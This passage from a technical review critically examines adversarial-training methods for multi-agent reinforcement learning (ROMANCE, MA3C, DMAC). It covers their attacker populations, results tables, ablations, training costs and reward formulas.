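The research group that developed MA3C first tried an explicit diversity rule on attacks against actions. *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents this method, called ROMANCE. The attacker picks a team member and forces it to take the action that the member's own value function ranks lowest. It can do this at most K times per episode, with K between 4 and 8 in the main tests, so it has to learn whom to attack and when. The training objective penalises the attacker for moving too far from a reference policy that rarely attacks, to stop it from using up its attacks at the start.

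ROMANCE measures the difference between attackers by the Jensen–Shannon divergence of their choices:

JSD = (1/n) Σⱼ KL( vⱼ ‖ v̄ )

Here vⱼ gives the probabilities with which attacker j picks each victim or holds back, v̄ is the average over all n attackers, and KL is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. For two attackers, the divergence is 0 if they have the same probabilities and ln 2, or about 0.69, if one always picks the first agent and the other always picks the second. The algorithm rewards the attackers for a higher divergence as well as for damage to the team.

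MA3C also keeps an archive of attackers, because a team that trains only against current attackers may forget how to deal with earlier ones. It updates the archive using a method inspired by evolution, in which stronger attackers are more likely to be chosen for further training. A newly trained attacker enters the archive if it differs enough from its nearest neighbour there. Otherwise, MA3C keeps one of the two at random. When the archive is full, MA3C removes the oldest attacker.

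Yuan, Zhang and colleagues compared ROMANCE with RAP on six StarCraft maps. Against strong attackers that neither team had seen, the ROMANCE team won between 66.5% and 90.5% of its battles, depending on the map. The RAP team won between 45.4% and 84.4%, and a team with no adversarial training won between 20.7% and 42.7%. ROMANCE was significantly better than RAP on four maps, with no clear difference on the other two. But the test attackers came from additional runs of ROMANCE's attacker generator, which favours the team trained on such attackers. Against random attacks, ROMANCE was significantly better than RAP on only one map.

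ROMANCE kept its advantage over RAP when the attackers had a larger budget than in training. On a map where both teams had trained with 8 attacks per episode, ROMANCE won 41.5% of its battles against 14 attacks, and RAP won 14.0%. Replays from another map suggest that the ROMANCE team had learned to retreat when an attack drew one unit away and wait for it to rejoin them. The team without adversarial training pressed on and took heavy losses.

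Later papers on attacks against actions and observations still use ROMANCE as a baseline, including *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* (Kazari and Dán, 2026) varies the attacker's goal, which RAP, ROMANCE and MA3C all hold fixed. Its model has a continuous range of adversaries with different objectives, and the team isn't told which one it faces. For example, an attacker whose goal is to make one particular delivery fail may behave quite differently from one whose goal is to minimize the team's score.

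### Telling message attackers apart

ROMANCE can compare attackers by their choice of victim because there are only a few possible victims. MA3C's attackers output long lists of real numbers, and two very different lists may have the same effect on the team. Yuan and colleagues therefore compare attackers by how the team behaves under attack.

For each attacker j, the algorithm runs the team under attack and records ten trajectories, each of which is the sequence of states in one episode. An encoder network converts every trajectory into a vector, and the average of these vectors becomes the attacker's identifier:

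zⱼ = (1/m) Σₖ f(τⱼₖ)

Here f is the encoder, τⱼₖ is the k-th trajectory under attacker j, and m is 10 by default. The distance between two identifiers measures how different the attackers are. The encoder is a transformer, a type of network that can weight some parts of a sequence more than others. Yuan and colleagues chose it because a few moments in an episode may reveal most of the difference between two attacks.

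Nobody labels the attacks by type, so the encoder needs another training signal. A second network, the decoder, receives zⱼ and the current state and predicts the next state. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the squared error:

L = Σ ‖sₜ₊₁ − ŝₜ₊₁‖²

where ŝₜ₊₁ is the prediction.

The corridor shows why this works. Suppose the target is on the right and the walker stands at position 0. Under one attacker it steps left to −1, and under another it steps right to +1. If the decoder were given only the current state, its best prediction would be 0, with a squared error of 1 each time. With an identifier that distinguishes the two attackers, it can predict both steps exactly. Training therefore pushes the encoder to record whatever changes the team's next move.

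An identifier therefore describes an attacker only in relation to the current team. If the team learns to ignore two different attacks, its trajectories will look much the same under both, and the method will treat the attackers as near-duplicates. That seems reasonable for training, since the team has little left to learn from either attack. But one of them could become dangerous again after the team's policy changes.

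Yuan and colleagues trained a population of attackers against a fixed StarCraft team to examine what this process produces. The attackers' average damage rose during training, and the final twenty were spread widely along a one-dimensional summary of their identifiers. This spread is weak evidence of variety, because the algorithm selects attackers by those same identifiers. Battle replays are more convincing. Besides the attacker that sent a false enemy position, they show one that made a Roach wander off and leave its teammate to fight alone, and another that kept the team's units passive during the fight.

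### One update of the population

MA3C keeps twenty attackers in a queue, ordered by age. With the default settings, one update runs as follows.

1. The algorithm picks a quarter of the population at random, which makes five attackers.
2. It trains a copy of each one with MATD3 for 10,000 samples against the current team. The population now has five candidates for entry.
3. It computes each candidate's identifier and finds the nearest attacker in the population.
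4. If the distance is greater than 0.25, the candidate enters and the oldest attacker leaves.
5. If the distance is 0.25 or less, the algorithm compares the damage the two attackers do. It keeps the stronger one and discards the other.

The population therefore always has twenty members. The following invented figures show three possible outcomes. The measure of damage is the team's success rate, so a lower rate means a stronger attacker.

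| Candidate | Distance to nearest attacker | Success rate against candidate | Success rate against nearest attacker | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 55% | 30% | A enters, the oldest attacker leaves |
| B | 0.10 | 35% | 50% | B replaces its neighbour |
| C | 0.08 | 60% | 45% | C is discarded |

Candidate A joins the population even though it is much weaker than its neighbour. Whether B and C join depends on their strength. After such a short period of training, a candidate's nearest neighbour will often be the attacker it was copied from. In that case, the rule keeps the copy only if the extra training made it stronger.

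The age rule can remove a strong attacker only because it is the oldest. If all five candidates were distant in every update, the whole population would be replaced in four updates. R-MACRL avoids this loss by keeping every attacker it has trained, but its table of pairings keeps growing. MA3C's population has a fixed size, but the team may stop practising against an attack before mastering it.

The threshold of 0.25 has no natural meaning because the encoder learns the scale of the identifiers. Yuan and colleagues chose it because it worked best among the values they tried in Gold Panner. At a threshold of zero, practically every candidate counts as distant and enters regardless of its strength, so the selection for variety disappears. They attribute the poor results at high thresholds to the algorithm giving less weight to attack strength. But their rule seems to imply the opposite, since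 at a very high threshold every candidate counts as close and has to compete on strength. A more likely cause is that a new but still weak type of attack can no longer enter the population and improve.

The three population methods differ mainly in where their variety comes from:

| | RAP | ROMANCE | MA3C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attackers change | The actions of a single agent | The actions of chosen team members | The messages on every channel |
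| Source of variety | Random starting weights | A reward for differing, plus selection | Selection |
| Measure of difference | None | Choice of victim | Behaviour of the attacked team |
| Treatment of two similar attackers | Keeps both | Keeps one at random | Keeps the stronger |

MA3C trains each attacker only to do damage, with no reward for being different from the others. The selection rule then determines which attackers stay in the population.

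### Alternating between the team and the population

The full method alternates between two phases.

In the team phase, the attackers stay fixed. At the start of each episode, the algorithm picks one of the twenty with equal probability, and that attacker alters the team's messages until the episode ends. The algorithm stores the episode in a buffer and trains the team on samples from that buffer, using the usual value-based method. The only difference from ordinary training is that the agents receive altered messages, so MA3C can work with different communication methods without changing how they combine messages.

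In the population phase, the algorithm loads the latest version of the team and holds it fixed while it updates the population of attackers ten times. The attackers learn to exploit the team's remaining weaknesses, and the team trains against them in the next team phase. Most experiments repeat the two phases 15 times. The harder version of Hallway needs 30 repetitions, Traffic Junction 20 and Gold Panner 6.

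Training the attackers uses a large share of the samples. If the 10,000 samples apply to each selected attacker, as the description suggests, one population phase uses 10 × 5 × 10,000 = 500,000 samples, compared with 205,000 or 505,000 for the team phase, depending on the task.

Two features of the team phase could leave gaps in the team's training. Every episode takes place under attack, so nothing in the procedure specifically protects performance without an attack. The attacker also stays the same throughout each episode. MA3C's agents act on their history as well as their latest messages, so they could in principle learn to identify which of the twenty attackers they face and adapt to it. A team that relied on this might do badly against an attacker that changed its method mid-episode. The agents in RAP have no memory, so they can't identify their opponent this way, though Vinitsky and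 colleagues suggest exploring this.

### An average over attackers instead of the worst case

The team's objective in MA3C is its average return over the population P:

J(π | P) = (1/|P|) Σ J(π | π̂), summed over all attackers π̂ in P

Yuan and colleagues argue that a team which has to perform well against every attacker in a varied population is less likely to fail completely. But a team can have a high average without performing well against every attacker. Suppose there are twenty attackers, and one team wins 90% of its battles against nineteen of them and 10% against the other, while a second team wins 80% against each. The first team averages 86%, so training with MA3C would favor it. An adaptive attacker that found the weakness could hold that team to 10%.

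The selection rule may make such a weakness harder to remove. A candidate that resembles an existing attacker can only replace it, so the number of attackers exploiting a serious weakness can't easily grow. If there is only one, it appears in just 5% of the training episodes. By contrast, the equilibrium in R-MACRL's response-oracle method can give more weight to the most harmful attackers.

Vinitsky and colleagues saw a related problem with domain randomisation, a method that trains a robot under many randomly chosen physical conditions. The Half-Cheetah robot learned to do well at low friction but did worse under other conditions. Its average reward was 3864, compared with 5659 for a robot trained without variation. They suspected that optimising an average caused the problem. It went away when they trained the robot on a different range of friction values, so the choice of conditions also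 mattered.

They point to a compromise called conditional value at risk, which averages over only the worst few cases, and suggest that RAP could use it by training against a subset of its strongest adversaries. MA3C could make the same change. If its objective counted only the two most damaging attackers out of twenty, the first team in the example above would score 50% and the second 80%, so training would favour the team without the weakness. Attacks that MATD3 never found, or that the queue had already dropped, would still not affect the score.

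## MA3C: results, ablations and training cost

Yuan and colleagues tested MA3C mainly on teams that use Full-Comm, in which every agent broadcasts its own observation. These teams trained on six tasks, two each from Hallway, StarCraft and Gold Panner. To check that MA3C also works with learned messages, they tested it with NDQ on a StarCraft map and TarMAC on Traffic Junction. They ran each experiment five times independently and reported means with standard deviations.

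| Task | What the team has to do | Budget ε |
|---|---|---|
| Hallway-6x6 | Reach the goal at the same moment from two corridors of length 6 | 1.5 |
| Hallway-4x5x9 | The same, from three corridors of lengths 4, 5 and 9 | 1 |
| 1o_2r_vs_4r | An Overseer guides two Roaches to four Reapers | 10 |
| 1o_10b_vs_1r | An Overseer guides ten Banelings to one Roach | 25 |
| GP-4r | Three agents gather at the gold on a map of four regions | 2 |
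| GP-9r | The same, on a map of nine regions | 2 |

### Rival training methods and three tests

Yuan and colleagues compared MA3C with AME, a defence that trains no attacker, and with four other baselines. The first trained a team without any attack, and the second added random noise to the team's messages during training. The third alternated between training the team and training a single attacker. To strengthen this baseline, they kept the attacker's past versions in a pool and trained the team against the whole pool. The fourth trained the team against a population of attackers that were not selected for variety, which is roughly RAP applied to messages.

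The pool already contains some variety, because an attacker behaves differently early in training than it does later. The comparison with MA3C therefore measures what twenty separately trained and selected attackers add over successive versions of a single attacker, not what many opponents add over one.

Yuan and colleagues then tested every team under three conditions: no attack, random noise, and twenty attackers that the team had not faced in training. To produce these attackers, they trained an extra population with MA3C's technique, divided that training into five equal stages and drew four attackers at random from each stage. A team's score is its average success rate against all twenty.

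### Scores against the held-out attackers

| Task | MA3C | No hardening | Noise training | Attacker pool | Population without selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway-6x6 | 0.91 ± 0.22 | 0.09 ± 0.19 | 0.61 ± 0.37 | 0.63 ± 0.42 | 0.57 ± 0.39 |
| Hallway-4x5x9 | 0.98 ± 0.01 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.13 ± 0.14 | 0.88 ± 0.14 | 0.96 ± 0.03 |
| 1o_2r_vs_4r | 0.67 ± 0.03 | 0.26 ± 0.12 | 0.51 ± 0.02 | 0.28 ± 0.01 | 0.54 ± 0.05 |
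| 1o_10b_vs_1r | 0.62 ± 0.03 | 0.57 ± 0.03 | 0.54 ± 0.03 | 0.61 ± 0.04 | 0.61 ± 0.02 |
| GP-4r | 0.81 ± 0.02 | 0.38 ± 0.02 | 0.41 ± 0.13 | 0.81 ± 0.02 | 0.68 ± 0.06 |
| GP-9r | 0.76 ± 0.03 | 0.30 ± 0.05 | 0.48 ± 0.11 | 0.76 ± 0.03 | 0.71 ± 0.01 |

On five of the six tasks, the attack severely harms the performance of an unhardened team. The worst case is Hallway-4x5x9, where the team's success rate falls from 1.00 to 0.00, while MA3C scores 0.98. A message in Hallway is a single number, probably the sender's position. If so, an error of one cell would be enough to make the agents arrive a step apart, which earns no credit. On 1o_2r_vs_4r, the unhardened team falls from 0.81 to 0.26, and MA3C scores 0.67.

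MA3C has the highest score, or ties for it, on every task, but it clearly beats all of its rivals on only one, 1o_2r_vs_4r. On Hallway-4x5x9, the population without selection does almost as well. On Hallway-6x6, MA3C's average is much higher than the others, but the standard deviations are so large that five runs are too few to show whether it is better.

*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) recommends ten training runs and 95% confidence intervals for research of this kind. With five runs, such an interval extends about 1.24 standard deviations on either side of the mean. On Hallway-6x6, the intervals are 0.91 ± 0.27 for MA3C and 0.63 ± 0.52 for the attacker pool, and they overlap heavily. On 1o_2r_vs_4r, the intervals are about 0.63 to 0.71 for MA3C and 0.48 to 0.60 for its closest rival.

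These intervals assume that the reported deviations measure differences between runs, which seems doubtful for at least one entry. Its reported standard deviation is 0.22, but five success rates with a mean of 0.91 can't have one above about 0.21, because no rate can exceed 1. The reported figure may also include differences between the twenty attackers.

A clear lead on one StarCraft map is also weak evidence for a general claim. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed a published comparison in which one learning method clearly beat another across 14 StarCraft maps. The difference disappeared when they kept only six of the maps.

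The map 1o_10b_vs_1r is a poor test of these defences, because the attack hardly works there. The unhardened team's score drops only from 0.63 to 0.57, although the budget is the largest of the six. Perhaps the ten Banelings make little use of their messages. The score of a team without communication would help test this explanation, but the comparison doesn't include one.

On both Gold Panner tasks, the attacker pool scored the same as MA3C, at 0.81 and 0.76. Their standard deviations also match, which is an odd coincidence. The attacker pool is the simpler method, but on these tasks it protected as well as MA3C and better than the population without selection.

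Yuan and colleagues argue that both populations outperform the pool, and that this shows the value of using a population. The results support this for MA3C on some tasks, but not for the population without selection, which beats the pool on Hallway-4x5x9 and 1o_2r_vs_4r, ties on 1o_10b_vs_1r and loses on the other three. If populations help at all here, the choice of attackers seems to matter more than their number.

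The evidence for selecting adversaries carefully is fairly good. MA3C beats the population without selection by 0.13 on both 1o_2r_vs_4r and GP-4r and by 0.05 on GP-9r, and all three differences are larger than the reported spread. On Hallway-6x6 the difference is 0.34, but the spread there is wide.

Surprisingly, the team trained against the attacker pool scores only 0.28 on 1o_2r_vs_4r, hardly better than a team with no hardening and much worse than one trained with noise. A plausible reason is that all the attackers in the pool descend from one another. If they settled on a single kind of attack, the team would have had no practice against other kinds.

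Training with random noise still performs much worse than MA3C on this map. Noise is unlikely to reproduce an attack such as the false enemy position, because it would have to indicate the same wrong place step after step. Yuan and colleagues also suspect that noise rarely covers such specific patterns.

They report that MA3C again did better than its rivals with NDQ on 1o_2r_vs_4r and TarMAC on a medium-sized Traffic Junction map. The budgets were 6 and 16. They give these results only as charts.

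### Performance without an attack and under noise

In this table, the first figure in each cell is the score without an attack and the second is the score under random noise.

| Task | MA3C | No hardening | Noise training | Attacker pool | Population without selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway-6x6 | 0.94 / 0.91 | 1.00 / 0.58 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.52 / 0.56 | 0.98 / 0.68 |
| Hallway-4x5x9 | 0.97 / 0.79 | 1.00 / 0.53 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.66 / 0.68 |
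| 1o_2r_vs_4r | 0.86 / 0.87 | 0.81 / 0.73 | 0.88 / 0.82 | 0.84 / 0.79 | 0.86 / 0.73 |
| 1o_10b_vs_1r | 0.62 / 0.67 | 0.63 / 0.60 | 0.60 / 0.56 | 0.57 / 0.60 | 0.62 / 0.53 |
| GP-4r | 0.87 / 0.88 | 0.88 / 0.86 | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.86 / 0.90 | 0.86 / 0.82 |
| GP-9r | 0.82 / 0.80 | 0.82 / 0.79 | 0.85 / 0.82 | 0.82 / 0.81 | 0.81 / 0.80 |

MA3C lowers clean performance only slightly, even though the team never trains without an attack. The largest loss is 0.06, on Hallway-6x6, and on 1o_2r_vs_4r the hardened team scores slightly higher than the unhardened one.

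The attacker pool does much worse on Hallway, where its clean scores are 0.52 ± 0.48 and 0.67 ± 0.47. On a scale from 0 to 1, a spread that wide means that some runs learned the task almost perfectly and others failed almost completely, so a developer with time for only one run would be taking a serious risk.

On Hallway-4x5x9, two of the hardened teams scored higher under attack than without it. The team trained against the population without selection scored 0.96 against the held-out attackers and 0.66 in the clean test, and the team trained against the pool scored 0.88 and 0.67. The walker had the same problem after it moved its dividing line. MA3C scored about the same in both tests, with 0.98 under attack and 0.97 without. This is some of the best evidence in the paper for a varied population, though the first team's clean score of 0.66 has a standard deviation of 0.46.

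Against random noise, noise training beats MA3C on both Hallway tasks, 0.97 to 0.91 and 1.00 to 0.79. MA3C does better on the two StarCraft maps, and the two methods score about the same on Gold Panner. A developer who expects only interference may therefore do just as well with noise training, which needs no trained attackers. But noise training can fail against deliberate attackers. On Hallway-4x5x9, the noise-trained team scored 1.00 under noise but 0.13 against the held-out attackers.

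MA3C's design would let a developer add random noise to the population as one more opponent. Yuan and colleagues don't report trying this, but it might close the gap on Hallway with little extra compute.

### Limits of the held-out test

The held-out attackers are new to MA3C's team, but they come from the same algorithm, with the same measure of variety, as the attackers the team trained with. Any kind of attack that this algorithm tends to miss is likely to be missing from both the training and the test. The tests of ROMANCE had the same bias.

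Vinitsky and colleagues could also test RAP on robots with altered friction, a change their adversaries might not have been able to imitate. The nearest equivalent test for MA3C is random noise, where its results are mixed.

The paper also doesn't specify which team the held-out attackers trained against. This could change how to interpret the whole comparison if, as Standen and colleagues hold, a learned attacker is tailored only to the team it trained against. If the attackers trained against an unhardened team, their attacks would be tailored to the unhardened teams in the comparison but not to MA3C. If they instead trained alongside a second MA3C team, they would probably resemble the attackers that the tested team had already faced in training.

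The held-out attackers were probably not adaptive, since the paper describes testing the different methods against one set of unseen attackers.

The scores on Hallway-4x5x9 support the same conclusion. MA3C's team succeeded 98% of the time against the held-out attackers but only 79% of the time under random noise, which isn't tailored to the team. Yuan and colleagues say the perturbation range in these tests was the same as in training. An attacker tailored to this team should be able to do at least as much damage as noise within the same limits, but the held-out attackers did none.

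Averaging over twenty attackers also hides how much damage the strongest ones do. Four of the twenty come from the first fifth of their population's training, when they had learned the least. MA3C's average success rate on GP-4r is 0.81, compared with 0.87 without an attack. Every attacker could have done slight damage, or sixteen could equally have done none while the other four cut the success rate to 0.57, which also averages 0.81. In the second case, a real attacker would use one of the four effective ones, and the success rate would be 0.57 rather than 0.81.

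A test with adaptive attackers would not have taken much compute. Yuan and colleagues had already trained new attackers against a fixed, unprotected team to compare attack algorithms, with a limit of 500,000 samples. That is about as many as the attackers use in one of the six population phases of a Gold Panner run. They could have frozen each hardened team and trained new attackers against it in the same way, as Xue and colleagues did with their filter.

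### Larger budgets and partial attacks

A real attacker may not keep to the budget the developers assumed. Yuan and colleagues therefore took teams trained at ε = 10 on 1o_2r_vs_4r and tested them at budgets from 5 to 80. On GP-4r, they trained at ε = 2 and tested from 1 to 8. They produced new attackers for each budget in the same way as before.

All the methods did worse as the budget grew, but MA3C had the highest win rate at every budget on the StarCraft map. This suggests that its advantage there doesn't depend on guessing ε correctly, though the doubts about how the attackers were made apply here too.

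In another experiment, teams trained under a much larger attack budget, 5 instead of 1 on Hallway-4x5x9 and 15 instead of 2 on GP-4r. Teams already hardened with MA3C adapted better than teams that started from scratch and teams that had first learned the task without attacks. The latter group is a sensible control because it shows that earlier practice alone doesn't explain the benefit. However, the comparison doesn't equalise total training time, since hardening a team with MA3C takes many times longer than training it without attacks.

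If the number in a Hallway message is the sender's position in cells, and the attacker can spend its whole budget on one message, then a budget of 5 lets it change any position in the two shorter corridors to any other. The receivers could then learn very little from those messages. A team that still succeeded would have to rely on something else, such as a fixed way of moving that doesn't depend on exact positions.

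Yuan and colleagues also tested MA3C against attackers who could reach only some of the channels. It scored 0.81 on 1o_2r_vs_4r, compared with 0.67 when every channel was open to attack, and 0.86 on GP-4r, compared with 0.81. On the StarCraft map, much of the remaining damage therefore seems to require access to most of the team's links, which many real attackers would not have.

### Which parts of the method matter

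The ablations, which change or remove one component at a time, all use Gold Panner. One replaces the transformer that turns trajectories into identifiers with a simpler encoder, which processes each state separately and averages the results over the episode. A decisive moment therefore counts no more than any other step. If two attacks lead to different behaviour in only 2 of 50 steps, averaging shrinks that difference to a twenty-fifth of its size.

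The table adds the attacker pool, which needs no encoder at all.

| Method | GP-4r, no attack | GP-4r, held-out attackers | GP-9r, no attack | GP-9r, held-out attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MA3C | 0.87 ± 0.02 | 0.81 ± 0.02 | 0.82 ± 0.01 | 0.76 ± 0.03 |
| MA3C, simple encoder | 0.90 ± 0.02 | 0.73 ± 0.04 | 0.82 ± 0.03 | 0.70 ± 0.06 |
| Population without selection | 0.86 ± 0.09 | 0.68 ± 0.06 | 0.81 ± 0.03 | 0.71 ± 0.01 |
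| Attacker pool | 0.86 ± 0.03 | 0.81 ± 0.02 | 0.82 ± 0.03 | 0.76 ± 0.03 |

On GP-4r, MA3C loses 7% of its clean score under attack, compared with 19% for the version with the simple encoder and 21% for the version without population selection. On GP-9r, the version with the simple encoder does no better than the one without selection. Selecting for variety thus helps only when the measure of variety is good enough. This fits Yuan and colleagues' explanation that the simple encoder misses the differences between some trajectories, so the population fails to cover some attacks.

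But the last row of the table shows that, on these two tasks, the full method only brings a population up to the level of the attacker pool. The ablations therefore show what a population needs to match the pool, but not which components are responsible for MA3C's lead on 1o_2r_vs_4r.

The remaining ablations vary three settings on GP-4r. None of them made much difference under random noise. Against the held-out attackers, the size of the population mattered least, and five attackers worked well. The share of the population that trains in each update mattered more. With a share of zero, the attackers never learn, so the team trains against twenty networks with random weights. This gave poor protection, so having different attackers is not enough if they are untrained.

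The third setting, the distance threshold, worked best at its default value. Yuan and colleagues measured the effect of all three settings with the same kinds of test they used for their main results. If they also used those results to choose the settings, the GP-4r score is probably a little too favourable. Vinitsky and colleagues guarded against this by choosing their settings on one group of simulated conditions and reporting results on another.

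### Training time

Yuan and colleagues measured the time for one complete training run on a server with an 80-core processor and four graphics cards.

| Method | GP-4r | GP-9r |
|---|---|---|
| MA3C | 5 days 2 h 56 min | 4 days 13 h 16 min |
| MA3C, simple encoder | 5 days 2 h 13 min | 4 days 9 h 18 min |
| Attacker pool | 1 day 5 h 36 min | 1 day 5 h 18 min |
| No hardening | 9 h 9 min | 8 h 31 min |

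On GP-4r, MA3C takes about 13 times as long as ordinary training and four times as long as the attacker pool. The transformer adds less than an hour there and about four hours on GP-9r, so nearly all the extra time comes from training and updating the attackers. The paper also lists graphics memory use as a drawback, but it rises only from 1,148 to 1,178 megabytes on GP-4r.

RAP avoids most of this overhead. Vinitsky and colleagues report that their population takes no longer to run than a single adversary, because the computer can process all the adversaries together. RAP also doesn't need to collect separate samples for its adversaries, as MA3C does. Its limit was memory, which ran out with more than eleven adversaries.

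These times look especially bad for MA3C because they come from Gold Panner, where the attacker pool reached the same scores in about a quarter of the time. On GP-4r, the extra 93 hours gave no measurable protection against the held-out attackers. On 1o_2r_vs_4r, the extra training may well be worth it, but the paper gives no times for StarCraft. Training there would probably take longer, since a StarCraft run alternates between team and attackers 15 times instead of 6, and Gorsane and colleagues count the StarCraft benchmark among the most computationally demanding in the field.

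When Yuan and colleagues measured training times, they gave the attacker pool and MA3C the same number of samples but not the same computing time. A test on 1o_2r_vs_4r with equal computing time would be useful. A longer run might help the pool, or it might just produce more attackers of the same kind.

MA3C uses the attackers only during training and adds no filter, so the finished team runs as fast as before. A smaller population could probably shorten training. MA3C updates a quarter of its population at a time, so with a population of five it would train one or two attackers per update instead of the current five. On GP-4r, the ablation suggests that this would reduce robustness only slightly.

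## DMAC: an adversary that cuts the most important channels

Teams that learn whom to talk to may come to depend on a few busy channels. Ma and colleagues found that 30% of the channels carried nearly 70% of the traffic in teams using T2MAC. If those channels fail, the agents lose much of their communication and have had little practice using the others. DMAC trains an adversary to find and cut the most important channels, then retrains the team under those cuts so that it spreads its communication more evenly.

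### How communication becomes concentrated

T2MAC's own training rule favours a small set of links. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *T2MAC*, have each agent turn what it observes into units of evidence for each possible action. With K actions and eₖ units of evidence for action k, the agent's uncertainty is

u = K / Σₖ (eₖ + 1)

An agent with five actions and no evidence has an uncertainty of 1, and 15 units of evidence bring it down to 5/20, or 0.25. A message's value is how much it lowers the receiver's uncertainty. During training, the algorithm labels a channel "retain" if this value exceeds a fixed threshold and "cut" if it doesn't, and a selector network learns to predict the labels. The agents therefore have no reason to keep a weaker channel open as a backup.

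The 70% figure is hard to reconcile with Ma and colleagues' other measurements. On StarCraft, the busiest T2MAC channel had a communication frequency of 47.3, and the average was 28.6. Even if the busiest 30% of channels had all reached 47.3, they would have carried only about 50% of the traffic (0.3 × 47.3 / 28.6). The same calculation gives at most 55% for Predator Prey. The 70% figure may come from a different task or measure. Traffic was still uneven, since the busiest channel on StarCraft carried almost six times as much as the quietest.

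### One masking agent for each pair

The adversary consists of masking agents, one for each pair of agents in the ego system, so a team of nine faces 36 of them. Each controls the channels in both directions between its pair. While the team's policy stays fixed, every time step runs as follows.

1. The algorithm represents the team as a graph. Each agent is a point with properties such as location, speed and health, and the distance between two agents gives the weight of the line that joins them.
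2. It computes a description eᵥ of each agent v by repeatedly adding the average of eᵤ / w(u, v) over the agent's neighbours u, where w(u, v) is the distance. Nearby teammates therefore count for more. If an agent's value is 1.0 and its neighbours have values of 0.4 at distance 1 and 0.8 at distance 4, the update adds the average of 0.4 and 0.2, which gives 1.3.
3. It joins this description to the agent's observation.
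4. Each masking agent receives the combined information for its two agents, estimates the value of cutting and of not cutting, and takes the better option.
5. The team acts on the messages that remain, and the environment returns a reward.

The graph is there because separate observations say little about how the team is arranged, which makes critical channels hard to find.

With 36 yes-or-no decisions, there are 2³⁶ (about 69 billion) possible sets of cuts at each step. DMAC avoids searching them by using the same kind of value decomposition as cooperative teams. A critic network combines the Q-values of all 36 masking agents into a total. Its weights cannot be negative, so a higher individual value never lowers the total. If each masking agent picks its own highest-valued option, the resulting set of cuts also has the critic's highest total.

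This shortcut causes a problem when the team has backup routes. Suppose two teammates send a third the same information. Cutting one channel achieves nothing and incurs a penalty, but cutting both deprives the receiver of the information. The critic can't represent this accurately, because if it rates cutting both as the best choice, it must also rate cutting either one alone at least as highly as cutting neither. DMAC is meant to create such backup routes, so retraining may make the team harder for this type of adversary to attack. Ma and colleagues note that other decomposition methods could replace this one.

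### A reward that breaks at zero

The attackers in R-MACRL and MA3C receive the negative of the team's reward. Ma and colleagues use a reciprocal instead:

r̂ = 1 / (S + c), where S = Σₜ γᵗ (w₁Rₜ + w₂Mₜ)

Here Rₜ is the team's reward at step t, Mₜ is the number of pairs cut at that step, w₁ and w₂ are weights, and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The adversary should earn more when the team's return is lower and when the adversary cuts fewer pairs. The invented cases below test this, with both weights set to 1 and c small enough to ignore.

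| Case | Team's return | Cuts | S | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 12 | 0.083 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 6 | 0.167 |
| C | −10 | 2 | −8 | −0.125 |
| D | −20 | 2 | −18 | −0.056 |

The formula orders A and B correctly, because the adversary gets a higher reward in B, where the team does worse. It also orders C and D correctly. But the adversary gets a higher reward in A than in D, although the team's return is 30 points higher in A. The reward has the same sign as the sum S, so the ordering fails when S can be either positive or negative. The adversary then gets its highest reward when S is just above zero and its lowest when S is just below zero.

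Traffic Junction is exposed to this problem because the team only ever receives penalties, while each cut adds a positive amount to S. In the version of Sukhbaatar and colleagues, every collision costs 10, and each car costs 0.01 for every step since it arrived. With ten cars that have each been present for ten steps, the delay penalty is 1. Applied to that single step, with both weights still at 1, the formula gives:

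- no cuts and no collision: S = −1, reward −1
- two cuts and no collision: S = 1, reward 1
- two cuts that cause a collision: S = −9, reward −0.11

The adversary's reward favors making two harmless cuts over causing a crash. If w₂ were 0.01, the last two sums would be −0.98 and −10.98, and the reward would correctly favor the crash. Whether the reward works on this task therefore depends on the weights.

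In other tasks, the team's return may cross zero even if the adversary cuts no channels. *AC2C* (2023), a paper on another communication method, uses a version of Predator Prey with a bonus for each capture and a penalty when predators collide, though Ma and colleagues may have used different rewards. StarCraft tasks usually give positive rewards, so the return should stay above zero there.

The constant c only moves the formula's breaking point from S = 0 to S = −c. The published objective has no other safeguard, although an implementation could add a constant to the team's rewards to keep S positive. Rewarding the adversary with −S would be simpler and would preserve the ordering for every value of S.

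Even when S is always positive, the reciprocal can give a higher average reward to an attack that does less damage on average. An attack that gives S = 2 half the time and S = 18 otherwise has an average sum of 10 and an average reward of 0.28. One that always gives S = 6 hurts the team more on average but gets a reward of only 0.17.

The paper is also unclear about when to take the reciprocal. The objective takes it once, over the whole episode, but the training rule uses an adversary reward at every step. If the code applies the formula at each step, the adversary gets a reward of 1/c for a step with no team reward and no cuts. With c = 0.01, that reward is 100, far more than any in the examples above. The adversary could then get the most reward by cutting no channels whenever the team isn't scoring.

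### Retraining the communication policy

After training the adversary, Ma and colleagues use the situations it creates to retrain the team's communication policy. When the adversary cuts a channel the agents rely on, they must get the information through another or do without it. Besides T2MAC, Ma and colleagues tested DMAC on I2C, the method from *Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2020).

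T2MAC's agents already train with missing messages. In Sun and colleagues' StarCraft tests, the agents used only 56% of the available communication during training. DMAC changes which messages go missing, because its adversary removes the ones that the selector would have kept.

Ma and colleagues measured how often the agents used each channel before and after retraining:

| Policy and task | Highest | Lowest | Average | Standard deviation |
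|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2MAC, StarCraft | 47.3 → 42.5 | 8.2 → 15.2 | 28.6 → 28.4 | 14.0 → 9.0 |
| T2MAC, Predator Prey | 44.2 → 36.5 | 8.5 → 15.5 | 23.9 → 26.1 | 12.6 → 7.2 |
| I2C, StarCraft | 51.2 → 41.2 | 8.0 → 15.0 | 30.0 → 28.2 | 13.6 → 8.8 |
| I2C, Predator Prey | 44.3 → 36.4 | 8.1 → 15.1 | 24.0 → 26.2 | 12.4 → 7.3 |

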